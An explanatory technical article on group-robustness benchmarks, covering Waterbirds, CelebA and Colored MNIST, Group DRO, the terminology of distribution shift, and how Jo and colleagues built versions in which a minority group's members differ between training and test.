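# Benchmarks in which a minority group changes between training and test

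## What do tests of group robustness measure, and what do they hold fixed?

A group robustness benchmark is a labelled dataset for testing whether a classifier works on every kind of example or only on the common kinds. Its builders sort the examples into groups, include few examples of some groups in the training data, and score each group separately at test time. Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to study spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that let a model guess the label from something other than what the label describes. Most of the benchmarks vary only how common each group is, but a few recent ones also vary what the members of a small group look like.

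The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out of photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which provides a species name and an outline for each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from another dataset, Places. The water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background.

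The background is a spurious attribute, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. (A mallard in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird.) A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list the number of training images in each:

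| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A minority group is one with few training examples, usually one where the correlation fails. The smallest here is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 images (1.2%).

### Why ordinary training fails on the small groups

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the model parameters that minimize the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that ERM assumes the test data follow the same distribution as the training data.

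A rule that classifies each image by its background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set right, or 95%, but it gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong. Those 56 errors barely affect the average accuracy, so a network that has learned to use the background has little left to gain from learning about the birds themselves.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard pretrained image network, on this data by ERM. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from those 56 did not carry over to new ones. With a strong penalty on large weights, it could no longer fit every training image, and the failure appeared in training too. Accuracy on the worst group was then 35.7% in training and 21.3% in test. The test average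 was still 95.7%, so the average hid the failure both with and without the penalty.

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. If a model has accuracy acc_g on group g, and group g makes up a share β_g of a population, then the model's accuracy on that population is Σ β_g acc_g. This is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the model's accuracy for every possible mix of the groups. The bound holds only while each acc_g stays the same, which requires the members of each group to keep looking as they did in the test set.

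In the Waterbirds test set, half of the birds in each class are on land and half are on water, because a test set with the training proportions would have had too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group reliably. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so that the average they report still describes the training population.

### CelebA and Colored MNIST

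The other two datasets in common use are less like Waterbirds than their constant pairing with it suggests. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs annotated for features such as hair colour, gender and eyeglasses. The task is to say whether a person is blond, and gender is the spurious attribute. The correlation between the two was already present in the photographs. Jo and colleagues report that the 162,770 training images show 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women, and 1,387 blond men (0.9% of the set).

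A classifier cannot use gender in place of hair colour the way it can use the background in place of the bird. Only about a quarter of the women in the training set are blond, so the best rule based on gender alone is to label everybody "not blond". But because 98% of the men are not blond, "not blond" is a safe guess whenever a man's hair is hard to judge. This weaker cue is still enough to cause many errors in the worst group, where the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues scored 41.1%, compared with 94.8% on average.

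The CelebA test set also keeps nearly the same group proportions as the training set. Blond men make up 180 of its 19,962 images, again 0.9%. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that blond people form a larger part of the test set than of the training set, but by the counts their share is slightly smaller, at 13.3% in the test set and 14.9% in the training set. The change of emphasis comes from the scoring, which can make the result depend on the 180 images of blond men alone. Each image is then worth more than half a percentage point, and Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one ERM model with a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%.

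Colored MNIST is the most artificial of the three datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), made it from MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits, in three steps:

1. Each image gets a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 0.25 the label flips to the other value. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
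3. The image gets a colour, red or green, that usually agrees with the final label in training and usually disagrees with it in test.

Their original version has two training sets, in which colour and label agree 80% and 90% of the time respectively. Jo and colleagues use one training set of 30,000 images, where the ratio of red to green is 8:2 for label 0 and 2:8 for label 1. In their test set of 20,000 images, the ratios are 1:9 and 9:1, so the correlation is reversed and stronger.

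The flipped labels make colour the better clue. In this training set the colour gives the right label 80% of the time and the digit only 75%. Where the two disagree, the odds favour the colour by four to three, so the most accurate rule for the training distribution follows the colour every time. ERM has every reason to find that rule, which is right on only 10% of the test images. The ERM scores that Jo and colleagues report fit this account: 12.9% on average and 3.4% on the worst group. (They define average accuracy with the training proportions as weights. A rule that follows colour would then score near 80%, so the 12.9% looks like a plain average over the test images.)

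The flips also limit how accurate a model can be if it ignores colour. Even if it reads every digit perfectly, it predicts the provisional label, which matches the final one three times in four. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on training methods for shifted data, therefore gives 75% as the test accuracy of a model that relies on shape alone. In the experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, a network that saw only grey images reached 73.0%.

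Using colour cannot lift the worst group above that ceiling either. Among red images, a low digit appears in about 75% of those with label 0 and 25% of those with label 1. A classifier that answers "0" more readily on red images gains accuracy on the label-0 group and loses it on the label-1 group, and the two accuracies cannot add up to more than 150%. The lower one is therefore at most 75%, apart from small deviations due to chance and slightly uneven numbers of low and high digits. A worst-group accuracy of 73% is close to the maximum on Colored MNIST, whereas on Waterbirds it would mean that the classifier got more than a quarter of some group wrong.

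"Minority" also has a looser meaning here. Each of the two groups that go against the correlation makes up about a fifth of its class, or about 3,000 training images if the classes are about equal in size. That is more than fifty times the number of waterbirds on land.

### What Group DRO prepares for

All three datasets fit one description. Let P be the distribution of the training data, α_g the proportion of group g, and P_g the within-group distribution, meaning what the examples of group g look like. Then

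P = Σ α_g P_g,

where the sum runs over the groups and the proportions add up to 1. To draw a training example from P, pick a group with probability α_g and then pick a member of it according to P_g. For Waterbirds the four proportions are 0.730, 0.038, 0.012 and 0.220. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the test distribution in the same way, as Σ β_g P_g. The proportions have new values, and the P_g are the same as before.

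The best-known training method for this setting is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for large neural networks. It belongs to a family of methods that replace the single training distribution with an ambiguity set, a set of test distributions for which the model should be ready, and then minimize the loss under the worst member of the set:

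min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss on an input x with label y, E_Q for the average under the distribution Q, and 𝒬 for the ambiguity set.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 𝒬, and a larger set does not always make the classifier more robust. Hu and colleagues studied sets that contain every reweighting of the training data within a certain distance of the original. They proved that for classification the method tends to return the classifier that is best for the training distribution, so the extra caution has no benefit. They attributed this partly to the losses used in classification and partly to the set being too broad, and proposed assuming some structure in the shift.

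Groups supply such a structure. In Group DRO the ambiguity set contains every mixture Σ q_g P_g whose weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when that group has all the weight. If the four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, no mixture does worse than 0.9. The search over infinitely many mixtures shrinks to a comparison of four numbers, and the objective becomes

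min over θ of max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when an example from that group has a high loss, and scales each update of the network by the weight of the example's group. It needs group labels for every training example but not for test examples. It also needs strong regularization, which limits how closely the network fits the data. If the network fits every training image perfectly, the loss is almost zero on every group, so the largest group loss is barely higher than the others. With a strong penalty on the network's weights, Group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 21.3% for ERM under the same penalty.

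The objective no longer depends on the original proportions α_g. The ambiguity set includes test populations in which waterbirds on land make up half of the examples, or all of them. But every mixture in the set keeps the within-group distributions P_g from training. Since P_g is unknown, the algorithm uses the group's training examples in its place.

That substitution can fail in two ways. First, the sample may be too small to represent the group well. Sagawa and colleagues measured this problem on Waterbirds, where accuracy under Group DRO with the strong penalty fell from training to test by 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 point on the largest. They compensated by adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups, which raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Second, the group itself may change, so that its test examples come from a distribution other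 than P_g. The added term was not designed for that case, because it estimates how much worse a model will do on new examples from the same distribution.

The standard Waterbirds test cannot measure how much a change within the minority group would matter, because its training and test birds come from the same collection, and Jo and colleagues found the minority group's species spread fairly evenly over both. They object that the assumption that a group stays the same between training and test often fails outside the benchmark, especially for small groups. They cite statistical theory for this rather than measured cases, but they also built versions of the three datasets that deliberately break the assumption. In their version of CelebA, for instance, the blond men wear glasses only in the test set. The original Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, little more than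 three for each of the 17 kinds of bird it labels "waterbird", which include albatrosses, puffins, mallards and loons. Training on it with Group DRO treats those 56 images as representative of all waterbirds on land.

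## What kind of shift is it when a group's make-up changes?

Waterbirds on land can make up the same proportion of the training and test sets even if the kinds of bird in that group differ between the two. Distribution shift theory has several names for differences between training and test data, but none of the common ones fits this case until we decide what counts as the input and as a group.

Let X be the input, such as an image, and Y its label. Their joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways:

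P(X, Y) = P(Y ∣ X) P(X) = P(X ∣ Y) P(Y).

P(Y ∣ X) is the probability of each label for a given input, and P(X ∣ Y) describes what the inputs with a given label look like. The standard kinds of shift change one part and keep another fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists four of them in this form:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y ∣ X) |
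| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X ∣ Y) |
| Concept shift | P(Y ∣ X) | P(X) |
| Subpopulation shift | the group proportions, from α_g to β_g | each within-group distribution P_g |

A hospital has a covariate shift if its patients get older but the risk of disease at each age stays the same. It has a label shift if more of its patients have flu during an epidemic but flu causes the same symptoms as before. It has a concept shift if a new guideline lowers the blood pressure that counts as hypertension, because the same reading can then get a different label.

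Each name describes the change through one factorization of P(X, Y), but the factors in the other factorization usually change too. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of all patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of having it. If 20% have flu, that chance rises to 67%. This is a pure label shift, yet P(Y ∣ X) has more than doubled for feverish patients. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, expect almost every real shift to be an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. They use these names for any change in P(X), P(Y) or P(Y ∣ X) respectively, and acknowledge in a footnote that "label shift" normally means that only P(Y) changes.

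### Within-group shift

A within-group shift changes the test mixture from Σ β_g P_g to Σ β_g Q_g, where Q_g differs from P_g for at least one group g. In the benchmarks of Jo and colleagues, the distribution changes for one minority group and stays the same for the other three groups. The group proportions may also change.

The two kinds of change affect a classifier differently. Take a fixed classifier, and let R_g be its average loss on group g as the group was in training and R′_g its average loss on the group as it is in the test. Then

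R_test − R_train = Σ (β_g − α_g) R_g + Σ β_g (R′_g − R_g).

The sum containing β_g − α_g is the effect of the new proportions. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) bounds this effect by how far the proportions move and how much the group losses differ. The effect is therefore zero for a classifier with the same loss on every group, whatever the new proportions are. The sum containing R′_g − R_g can still be nonzero for such a classifier, because R′_g is the loss on examples of a kind that the training set may not contain.

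Every term in that sum is also multiplied by β_g, so a within-group shift in a small group barely changes the average. If accuracy on CelebA's blond men, who make up 0.9% of the test set, falls by 30 percentage points, average accuracy falls by 0.27 points.

The usual definition of subpopulation shift requires the distribution within each group to stay fixed, so a within-group shift violates it. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) uses a looser definition. It requires only that every classifier under consideration have the same expected loss on each group before and after the shift, so a group's appearance may change as long as those losses stay the same.

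### What "conditional" refers to

Jo and colleagues call this a conditional or intra-group distribution shift. "Conditional" here means conditional on group membership. P_g is P(X ∣ Y = y, A = a), the distribution of inputs given the label y and the spurious attribute a. The word is easy to misread because in discussions of covariate and concept shift, the relevant conditional distribution is P(Y ∣ X), the label given the input.

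An older meaning lies close to theirs. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), a conditional shift is a change in P(X ∣ Y), within certain constraints, while P(Y) stays fixed. The spurious attribute does not appear in this definition. Since

P(X ∣ y) = Σ_a P(a ∣ y) P(X ∣ y, a),

the distribution of a class can change because the members of one group look different, or because the mix of groups inside the class is different. The ordinary Waterbirds test already changes P(X ∣ Y) through the mix: 95% of the waterbirds have a water background in training and 50% in the test. Only a change in P(X ∣ y, a) is a within-group shift.

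*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) adds that conditional shift in the older sense is ill-posed without further constraints, because labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs are generally not enough to determine the new P(X ∣ Y). The problem is worse for a new Q_g, because robust training methods usually don't have even unlabelled test inputs.

Other authors use "conditional" for nearly the opposite case. The "conditional probability shift" of *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) is a change in how common a disease is at each age, while the distribution of symptoms given age and disease stays the same. If age is the spurious attribute, this is a subpopulation shift with every P_g fixed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies the same structure with demographic groups, where a group is everyone with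 the same value of the demographic attribute, whatever their label. A change in label frequencies within such a group is a change between groups in the Waterbirds sense, where the label helps define the group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses "presentation shift" for a difference in P(X ∣ Y), but between subgroups of people rather than between training and test data. Terms vary so much (label shift is also called "prior shift" and "target shift") that it is safer to identify a shift by its formula than by its name.

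### Does the probability of the label change?

Jo and colleagues made their shifted CelebA by limiting the blond men in the training set to those without glasses and the blond men in the test set to those with glasses. Is this a covariate shift, where P(Y ∣ X) stays the same, or a concept shift, where it changes?

Suppose you can always tell from a photograph whether the person in it is blond. The probability of "blond" given the whole image is then 0 or 1, and it is the same whether the photograph is in the training set or the test set. Since P(Y ∣ X) stays fixed and only P(X) changes, the shift is formally a covariate shift.

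It is an awkward case of covariate shift, however, because the test photographs of blond men lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Test photographs are new in any benchmark, but here even unlimited sampling from the training distribution would never produce a blond man with glasses. A common remedy for covariate shift gives more weight to the training examples that are more typical of the test data, but here there are no such examples to weight.

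In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) compared the training distribution with an ideal one in which all combinations of label and spurious attributes are equally common. For each distribution, they took the best features to be the most compact ones that contain everything useful for predicting the label. They showed that if the two distributions have the same support and differ only by a covariate shift, the features that are best in training are also best under the ideal distribution. If the training support is smaller, the features that are best in training may include spurious ones or lack necessary ones.

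In the glasses split, for example, the rule "blond hair means blond, unless the person is a man with glasses" is right on every training image, as is the rule that looks at hair alone, but it is wrong on every blond man in the test. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves more generally that once a representation puts some input outside the training support, some predictor that was optimal in training will do almost as badly as possible on some test distributions. This is a worst case over all the optimal predictors, and does not establish which of them a real network will learn.

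The other way to look at the split is through features coarser than the whole image. Take an invented training set of 1,000 men. Of the 900 who are not blond, 100 wear glasses, and of the 100 who are blond, 10 do. Now remove those 10. The test set has 500 men who are not blond, 50 of them with glasses, and 10 blond men, all with glasses. The share of blond men in each column is:

| | Men with glasses | Men without glasses |
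|---|---|---|
| Training, before the removal | 10 of 110 (9.1%) | 90 of 890 (10.1%) |
| Training, after the removal | 0 of 100 (0%) | 90 of 890 (10.1%) |
| Test | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 0 of 450 (0%) |

Before the removal, glasses were almost useless for predicting a man's hair colour. Afterwards, no man with glasses is blond in training, but every blond man in the test wears glasses, so the relation has reversed. The share of men who wear glasses has barely changed (10.1% in training, 11.8% in the test). For anyone who could see only whether a man wears glasses, this would be almost a pure concept shift.

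Bayes' rule separates the two causes. Among men with glasses, the odds of being blond are

[P(glasses ∣ blond man) / P(glasses ∣ non-blond man)] × [P(blond ∣ man) / P(non-blond ∣ man)].

The within-group shift raises the ratio in the left bracket from 0 to 10. The change in group proportions lowers the ratio in the right bracket from 90/900 to 10/500, or from 0.1 to 0.02. The odds in the test are therefore 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, or one to five, which gives the 16.7% in the table. If blond men had been as common in the test as in training, half of the men with glasses in the test would have been blond.

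Both descriptions of the split are correct. The probability of a label given a coarse feature is an average over all the images that share the feature, so it can change when the mix of images changes, even if no image's label does. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that a covariate shift in X is guaranteed, in general, to be a covariate shift in a learned representation of X only if the representation is invertible, meaning that the image can be reconstructed from it. Classifiers discard most of the image. If a network's features preserve hair colour, P(Y ∣ features) does not change, but if they blur hair colour and preserve gender and glasses, the network encounters the reversal shown in the table. The type of shift therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset.

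Tabular data are coarse because a spreadsheet records only a few facts about each person, which may be why changes in P(Y ∣ X) are so common there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that these were the most common kind of shift in five tabular datasets, and warned that conclusions from benchmarks that focus on covariate shift can fail when P(Y ∣ X) changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y∣X-Shifts* (2024) mentions missing variables whose distribution shifts. Hair colour is such a variable in the table of men and glasses.

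Colored MNIST needs separate treatment, because with its flipped labels even the whole image does not settle the label. In the training set of Jo and colleagues, a red image of a low digit has label 0 with probability

(0.75 × 0.8) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 92%.

In the ordinary test set, the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 25%, so the standard benchmark changes P(Y ∣ X). The shifted version rotates the red test images with label 1 by 90 degrees, so any red digit that is still upright must have label 0. The probability for our red low digit is then 100%, which means the rotation changes the label probabilities of unrotated images too.

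### The answer depends on how finely the groups are drawn

Everything so far has treated blond men as one group. Suppose now that glasses become part of the group label. The men in the invented example then fall into four groups, with these shares:

| Group | Training (990 men) | Test (510 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond, glasses | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Not blond, no glasses | 80.8% | 88.2% |
| Blond, glasses | 0% | 2.0% |
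| Blond, no glasses | 9.1% | 0% |

The men in each of the four groups, including blond men with glasses, can look just as they did before the removal. Only the groups' proportions have changed, so the same split that was a within-group shift is now a subpopulation shift, with one group absent from training and another absent from the test.

Yang and colleagues would accept that description, since their framework lets a subpopulation's proportion be zero. They note that different definitions of the subpopulations lead to vastly different problems. One of their four basic types of subpopulation shift is "attribute generalization", in which an attribute has zero probability in training but a positive probability in the test. In NICO++, one of their twelve datasets, the smallest training group has no images.

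A more specific name is compositional shift, which *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) defines by two conditions. Inputs with a given combination of attributes look the same in training and test, and the test contains combinations that never occurred in training, though each single attribute value did. The paper's running example is Waterbirds with all the waterbirds on land removed from the training set. The glasses split meets the second condition, since the CelebA training set still has blond people, men and people with glasses. So does the shifted Waterbirds, where seabirds appear over water in training and over land only in the test. The rotated digits do not, because no training digit is rotated, so the attribute value itself is new.

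Zhou and colleagues call a partition clean if each group has one label and one value of every spurious attribute, so two labels and two binary attributes make eight groups. Adding attributes quickly leaves few examples per group. CelebA's training set has only 1,387 blond men, and eleven binary attributes would divide them into 2,048 groups, so some groups would be empty even before anyone modified the dataset. At the extreme, every possible image is its own group, and every change in P(X) is a subpopulation shift.

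"Within-group shift" therefore means shift within a stated set of groups, which for Jo and colleagues is the usual four. Redrawing the groups changes what the problem is called but doesn't make it easier. A method given only the four group labels has no information about who wears glasses, and splitting them into eight leaves one group with no training examples, so the method cannot estimate that group's loss.

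### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed a scheme that cuts across these names. They assume a fixed rule that determines the label from some features of the input, and they assume equal label frequencies in training and test (reweighting the examples can arrange this). The remaining features, which do not determine the label, are the ones that cause trouble. Let p and q be the training and test distributions of such a feature z. The values of z fall into a set S, where p(z) or q(z) is zero, and a set T, where both are positive. Diversity shift measures the change on S:

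D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

It is large when the test brings in values that training lacked, or the reverse. Correlation shift measures, on T, how much the link between feature and label has changed:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y ∣ z) − q(y ∣ z)| dz.

The square root limits the weight of rare values, and both measures lie between 0 and 1. By their estimates, most existing datasets show almost only one of the two kinds of shift. Colored MNIST and a modified CelebA show mainly correlation shift, while collections of distinct domains such as PACS show mainly diversity shift. Of the 15 training methods they compared with ERM, none beat it on both kinds of dataset. Group DRO ranked above ERM on the correlation-shift datasets and below it on the diversity-shift datasets. Its advantage came only from Colored MNIST, where it scored 32.5% and ERM scored 29.9%.

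Whether the glasses split is a diversity shift or a correlation shift depends on how the feature is defined. In the example of the invented men, counting each blond man in the test five times equalizes the label frequencies. If the feature is "glasses", it lies entirely in T, because men with and without glasses occur in both sets. The diversity shift is then 0 and the correlation shift is 0.15. If the feature is the combination of hair colour and glasses, "blond with glasses" is missing from training and "blond without glasses" from the test. Both combinations then belong to S, so the diversity shift is 0.09 and the correlation shift is 0.

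A strict reading of the definition favours the first pair of numbers, because hair colour determines the label and so is not among the features to be measured. In practice, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict from an image and its label whether the example comes from the training or the test set, and they estimate both shifts from the features it learns rather than from hand-picked ones. The network could identify the blond men in the test set from glasses and the label alone, or it could learn a feature that combines glasses with hair, so the estimate for a split like this might indicate either kind of shift.

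The rotated digits are less ambiguous. Ye and colleagues ran a similar check on Colored MNIST. They kept the link between colour and label constant and added blue, a colour absent from training, to the test digits. The estimated diversity shift rose from 0.00 to 0.93, while the correlation shift stayed at 0.00. A rotated digit is new to the classifier in the same way as a blue one. In the shifted Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label also reverses, so that test set combines both kinds of shift.

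## How were the shifted versions of Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA built?

Jo and colleagues started from the three standard datasets, picked one small group in each, and gave that group different members in training and test. They chose which existing images could appear in each set for Waterbirds and CelebA, but altered the test images for Colored MNIST.

| Dataset | Group that changes | Its training images | Its test images |
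|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Red images with label 1 | Upright digits | Digits rotated by 90° |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | Waterfowl | Seabirds |
| CelebA | Blond men | Without glasses | With glasses |

### Colored MNIST

The shifted version of Colored MNIST is built like the ordinary one, with one added step. After every image has its final label and colour, the red test images with label 1 are rotated by 90 degrees, while the training images in the same group stay upright.

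Rotation doesn't remove any images, so the group sizes follow from the colour ratios. If the two labels are equally common, the sizes are roughly these:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, label 0 | 12,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Green, label 0 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| Red, label 1 | 3,000, upright | 2,500 | 9,000, rotated |
| Green, label 1 | 12,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |

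The rotated images make up about 45% of the test set, so this "minority" is one of the two largest groups there.

Membership of the group depends on the label after the random flips, so about a quarter of the rotated images show a low digit whose label was flipped from 0 to 1. For example, a red 3 in the test set is turned on its side if its label was flipped and left upright otherwise.

Rotating an image does not change which digit it shows. A 6 on its side can look like a 9 turned the other way, but the confusion is harmless because both are high digits. Rotation does change the appearance of some digits more than others, and a quarter turn makes a 7 look quite different but leaves a 0 looking much the same.

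Colored MNIST has two equally small training groups, red images with label 1 and green images with label 0. Both reverse the usual link between colour and label, so Jo and colleagues could have rotated either, and they rotated only the red images. The green group can therefore serve as a comparison. If a model does much worse on the rotated group than on the green one, group size and reversed colours are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The other two datasets have no second group of similar size to compare with. In the original Waterbirds, the next smallest training group is more than three times as large as waterbirds on land, and in CelebA the next smallest is more than sixteen times as large as blond men.

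### Waterbirds

The "waterbird" class was a union of two kinds of bird from the start, seabirds and waterfowl. Jo and colleagues split the waterbirds on land along that line, using the species names that come with the bird photographs:

- **Training (waterfowl):** gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser and Pacific loon.
- **Test (seabirds):** albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, guillemot, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern.

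The two names are loose. Biologists do not count grebes and loons as waterfowl, and plenty of gulls, terns and pelicans live inland. The split is still a clean one in the sense that matters for the benchmark, since no kind of bird is on both lists. (While building it, Jo and colleagues also corrected the labels of three landbird species that had ended up among the waterbirds.)

The restriction applies only to waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on water, which have 1,057 training images in the original dataset, can still be of either kind. A network therefore trains on correctly labeled puffins and gulls, but only over water, which makes the spurious correlation perfect for these species.

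If each of the 17 kinds of bird had supplied an equal share of the original 56 training images on land, removing the seabirds would leave about 16 images, from the five kinds of waterfowl. The real number may well be lower, since "gull" and "tern" each cover many species. But the group could have stayed at 56 or grown if waterfowl from the test set replaced the seabirds, or if the builders pasted more waterfowl onto forest scenes.

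### CelebA

The shifted version of CelebA uses the dataset's eyeglasses annotation to filter the blond men, but does not filter the women or the other men.

Most blond men in the original training, validation and test sets have no glasses, so filtering removes few images from the training group and most of those in the test group. If, for illustration, one blond man in ten wore glasses, the training group would shrink from 1,387 images to about 1,250, and the test group from 180 to 18. Each test image would then account for 5.6 percentage points of accuracy on the group. For a model with a true accuracy of 60% on such images, the standard error from the choice of test images alone would be about 12 points.

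If the builders moved the blond men with glasses from the training and validation sets to the test set, the same one-in-ten share would give about 175 test images, nearly as many as in the original, and the standard error would fall to about 4 points.

### Dropped, moved or replaced?

Jo and colleagues' description fits more than one of these procedures. They write that they "include only" images without glasses in training and only images with glasses at test time, which suggests that they dropped the rest. Elsewhere they describe a change in how minority samples are "partitioned between training and testing", which is equally consistent with moving images from one set to the other. They also stress that the failure they found appears without synthetic noise or external shifts. This makes it less likely that they created new images, at least for Waterbirds and CelebA, but they could have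 either dropped or moved existing ones.

The written description specifies what kind of image each minority group contains in training and in test. Readers can't determine from it how large the shifted groups in Waterbirds and CelebA are, or what happened to the images that no longer fit. For exact numbers, they can check the charts where Jo and colleagues compare the original and shifted groups, or the code they released.

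It is also unclear whether the validation sets have waterfowl or seabirds on land in Waterbirds, blond men with or without glasses in CelebA, and upright or rotated red digits in Colored MNIST, because the descriptions of all three constructions refer only to training and test.

Jo and colleagues choose the training settings and when to stop training by the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so it matters whether the blond men in that set wear glasses. If they do, the selection uses some information about the test for every method, even though no method trains on those images. If they don't, the selection favours models that do well on the old version of the group. The original CelebA validation set also has only 182 blond men, and filtering for glasses would leave a small fraction of them.

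Jo and colleagues kept the shift out of the tuning for one setting, the parameter ε in their own training method, which controls how large a change within a group the method prepares for. They set ε using only the training data. They arranged each group's training images along a line with t-SNE, which places images near each other when the network represents them similarly. Among waterbirds on land, most birds at one end of the line had long beaks and most at the other had short ones. They held out the top fifth of the line as validation data, then the bottom fifth, and picked the value of ε that gave the best accuracy on the minority group across the two held-out sets.

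That procedure produces a small within-group shift without any annotation, but it measures accuracy only roughly for a group this small. A fifth of the original 56 waterbirds on land is 11 images, so each image changes the accuracy by nine points.

### What the network has seen before the test

The three datasets differ in how much the training set can teach a network about the new members of the group.

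The training set contains seabirds, but none on land. A network that learned to recognise birds and ignore backgrounds would have seen correctly labelled gulls and puffins, so a forest behind them would make no difference. The training set also includes people with glasses. Jo and colleagues refer at one point to glasses as absent from it, but the filter they describe excludes glasses only among blond men. A network that judged only hair colour could classify a blond man with glasses from what it learned about everybody else.

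The training set contains no sideways digits of any colour or label. A network could therefore fail on the rotated group even if it ignored colour (the spurious attribute) and classified every upright digit correctly.

Waterbirds and CelebA also differ in whether a feature familiar from training helps in the test. Every seabird in the Waterbirds training set has the label "waterbird", so recognising a seabird helps the network choose the right label in the test. In the shifted CelebA training set, no man with glasses is blond, so glasses can lead the network to the wrong label.

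### A general recipe

Jo and colleagues do not set out a general procedure, but their examples suggest one that would work for other datasets.

1. **Choose the group.** The natural candidate is the smallest group in which the spurious correlation fails, because its training examples are the least likely to cover everything the group can contain.
2. **Choose a within-group attribute.** It must vary among the members of the group while leaving both the label and the spurious attribute intact. Glasses do not change the colour of anyone's hair. Hats would be a poor choice, because a hat can hide the hair, and a model might then fail simply because the answer is no longer visible.
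3. **Partition the group.** Put members with one value of the attribute in training and members with the other value in the test. Decide at this point which kind the validation set will hold.
4. **Hold the other groups fixed.** If glasses also disappeared from the training images of women and of men who are not blond, the test would contain a new feature as well as a new combination, like the rotated digits.
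5. **Count what remains.** Record the size of the altered group in every set, before and after, and what happened to the images that no longer fit.

Step 3 can be written with the notation used so far. Let r be the share of group g that has the attribute, and let P_g0 and P_g1 be the distributions of its members without and with it. Then

P_g = (1 − r) P_g0 + r P_g1.

An ordinary benchmark has about the same r in training and test. In the glasses split, r is 0 in training and 1 in test.

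Because of step 2, the recipe only works on datasets where someone has recorded the attribute. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that their image datasets have explicit labels for such features and that these labels are difficult to obtain for text. Transforming the images, as in Colored MNIST, avoids the need for annotation and keeps the group sizes unchanged, but it may introduce something that no training group contains.

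It also matters which part of the minority group goes into training. In CelebA, the choice was nearly forced, because a training group of only blond men with glasses would be very small. In Waterbirds, either seabirds or waterfowl could have gone into training. Seabirds make up 12 of the 17 kinds of waterbird, so training on waterfowl means the network learns from the less varied part of the group and is tested on the more varied part. The reverse split might be easier or harder.

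### How realistic is a complete separation?

Jo and colleagues justify the design by arguing that a minority group has few training examples, which may misrepresent the group. They regard shifts within such groups as a natural consequence of underrepresentation, so the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper calls the new settings "realistic minority group distribution shifts".

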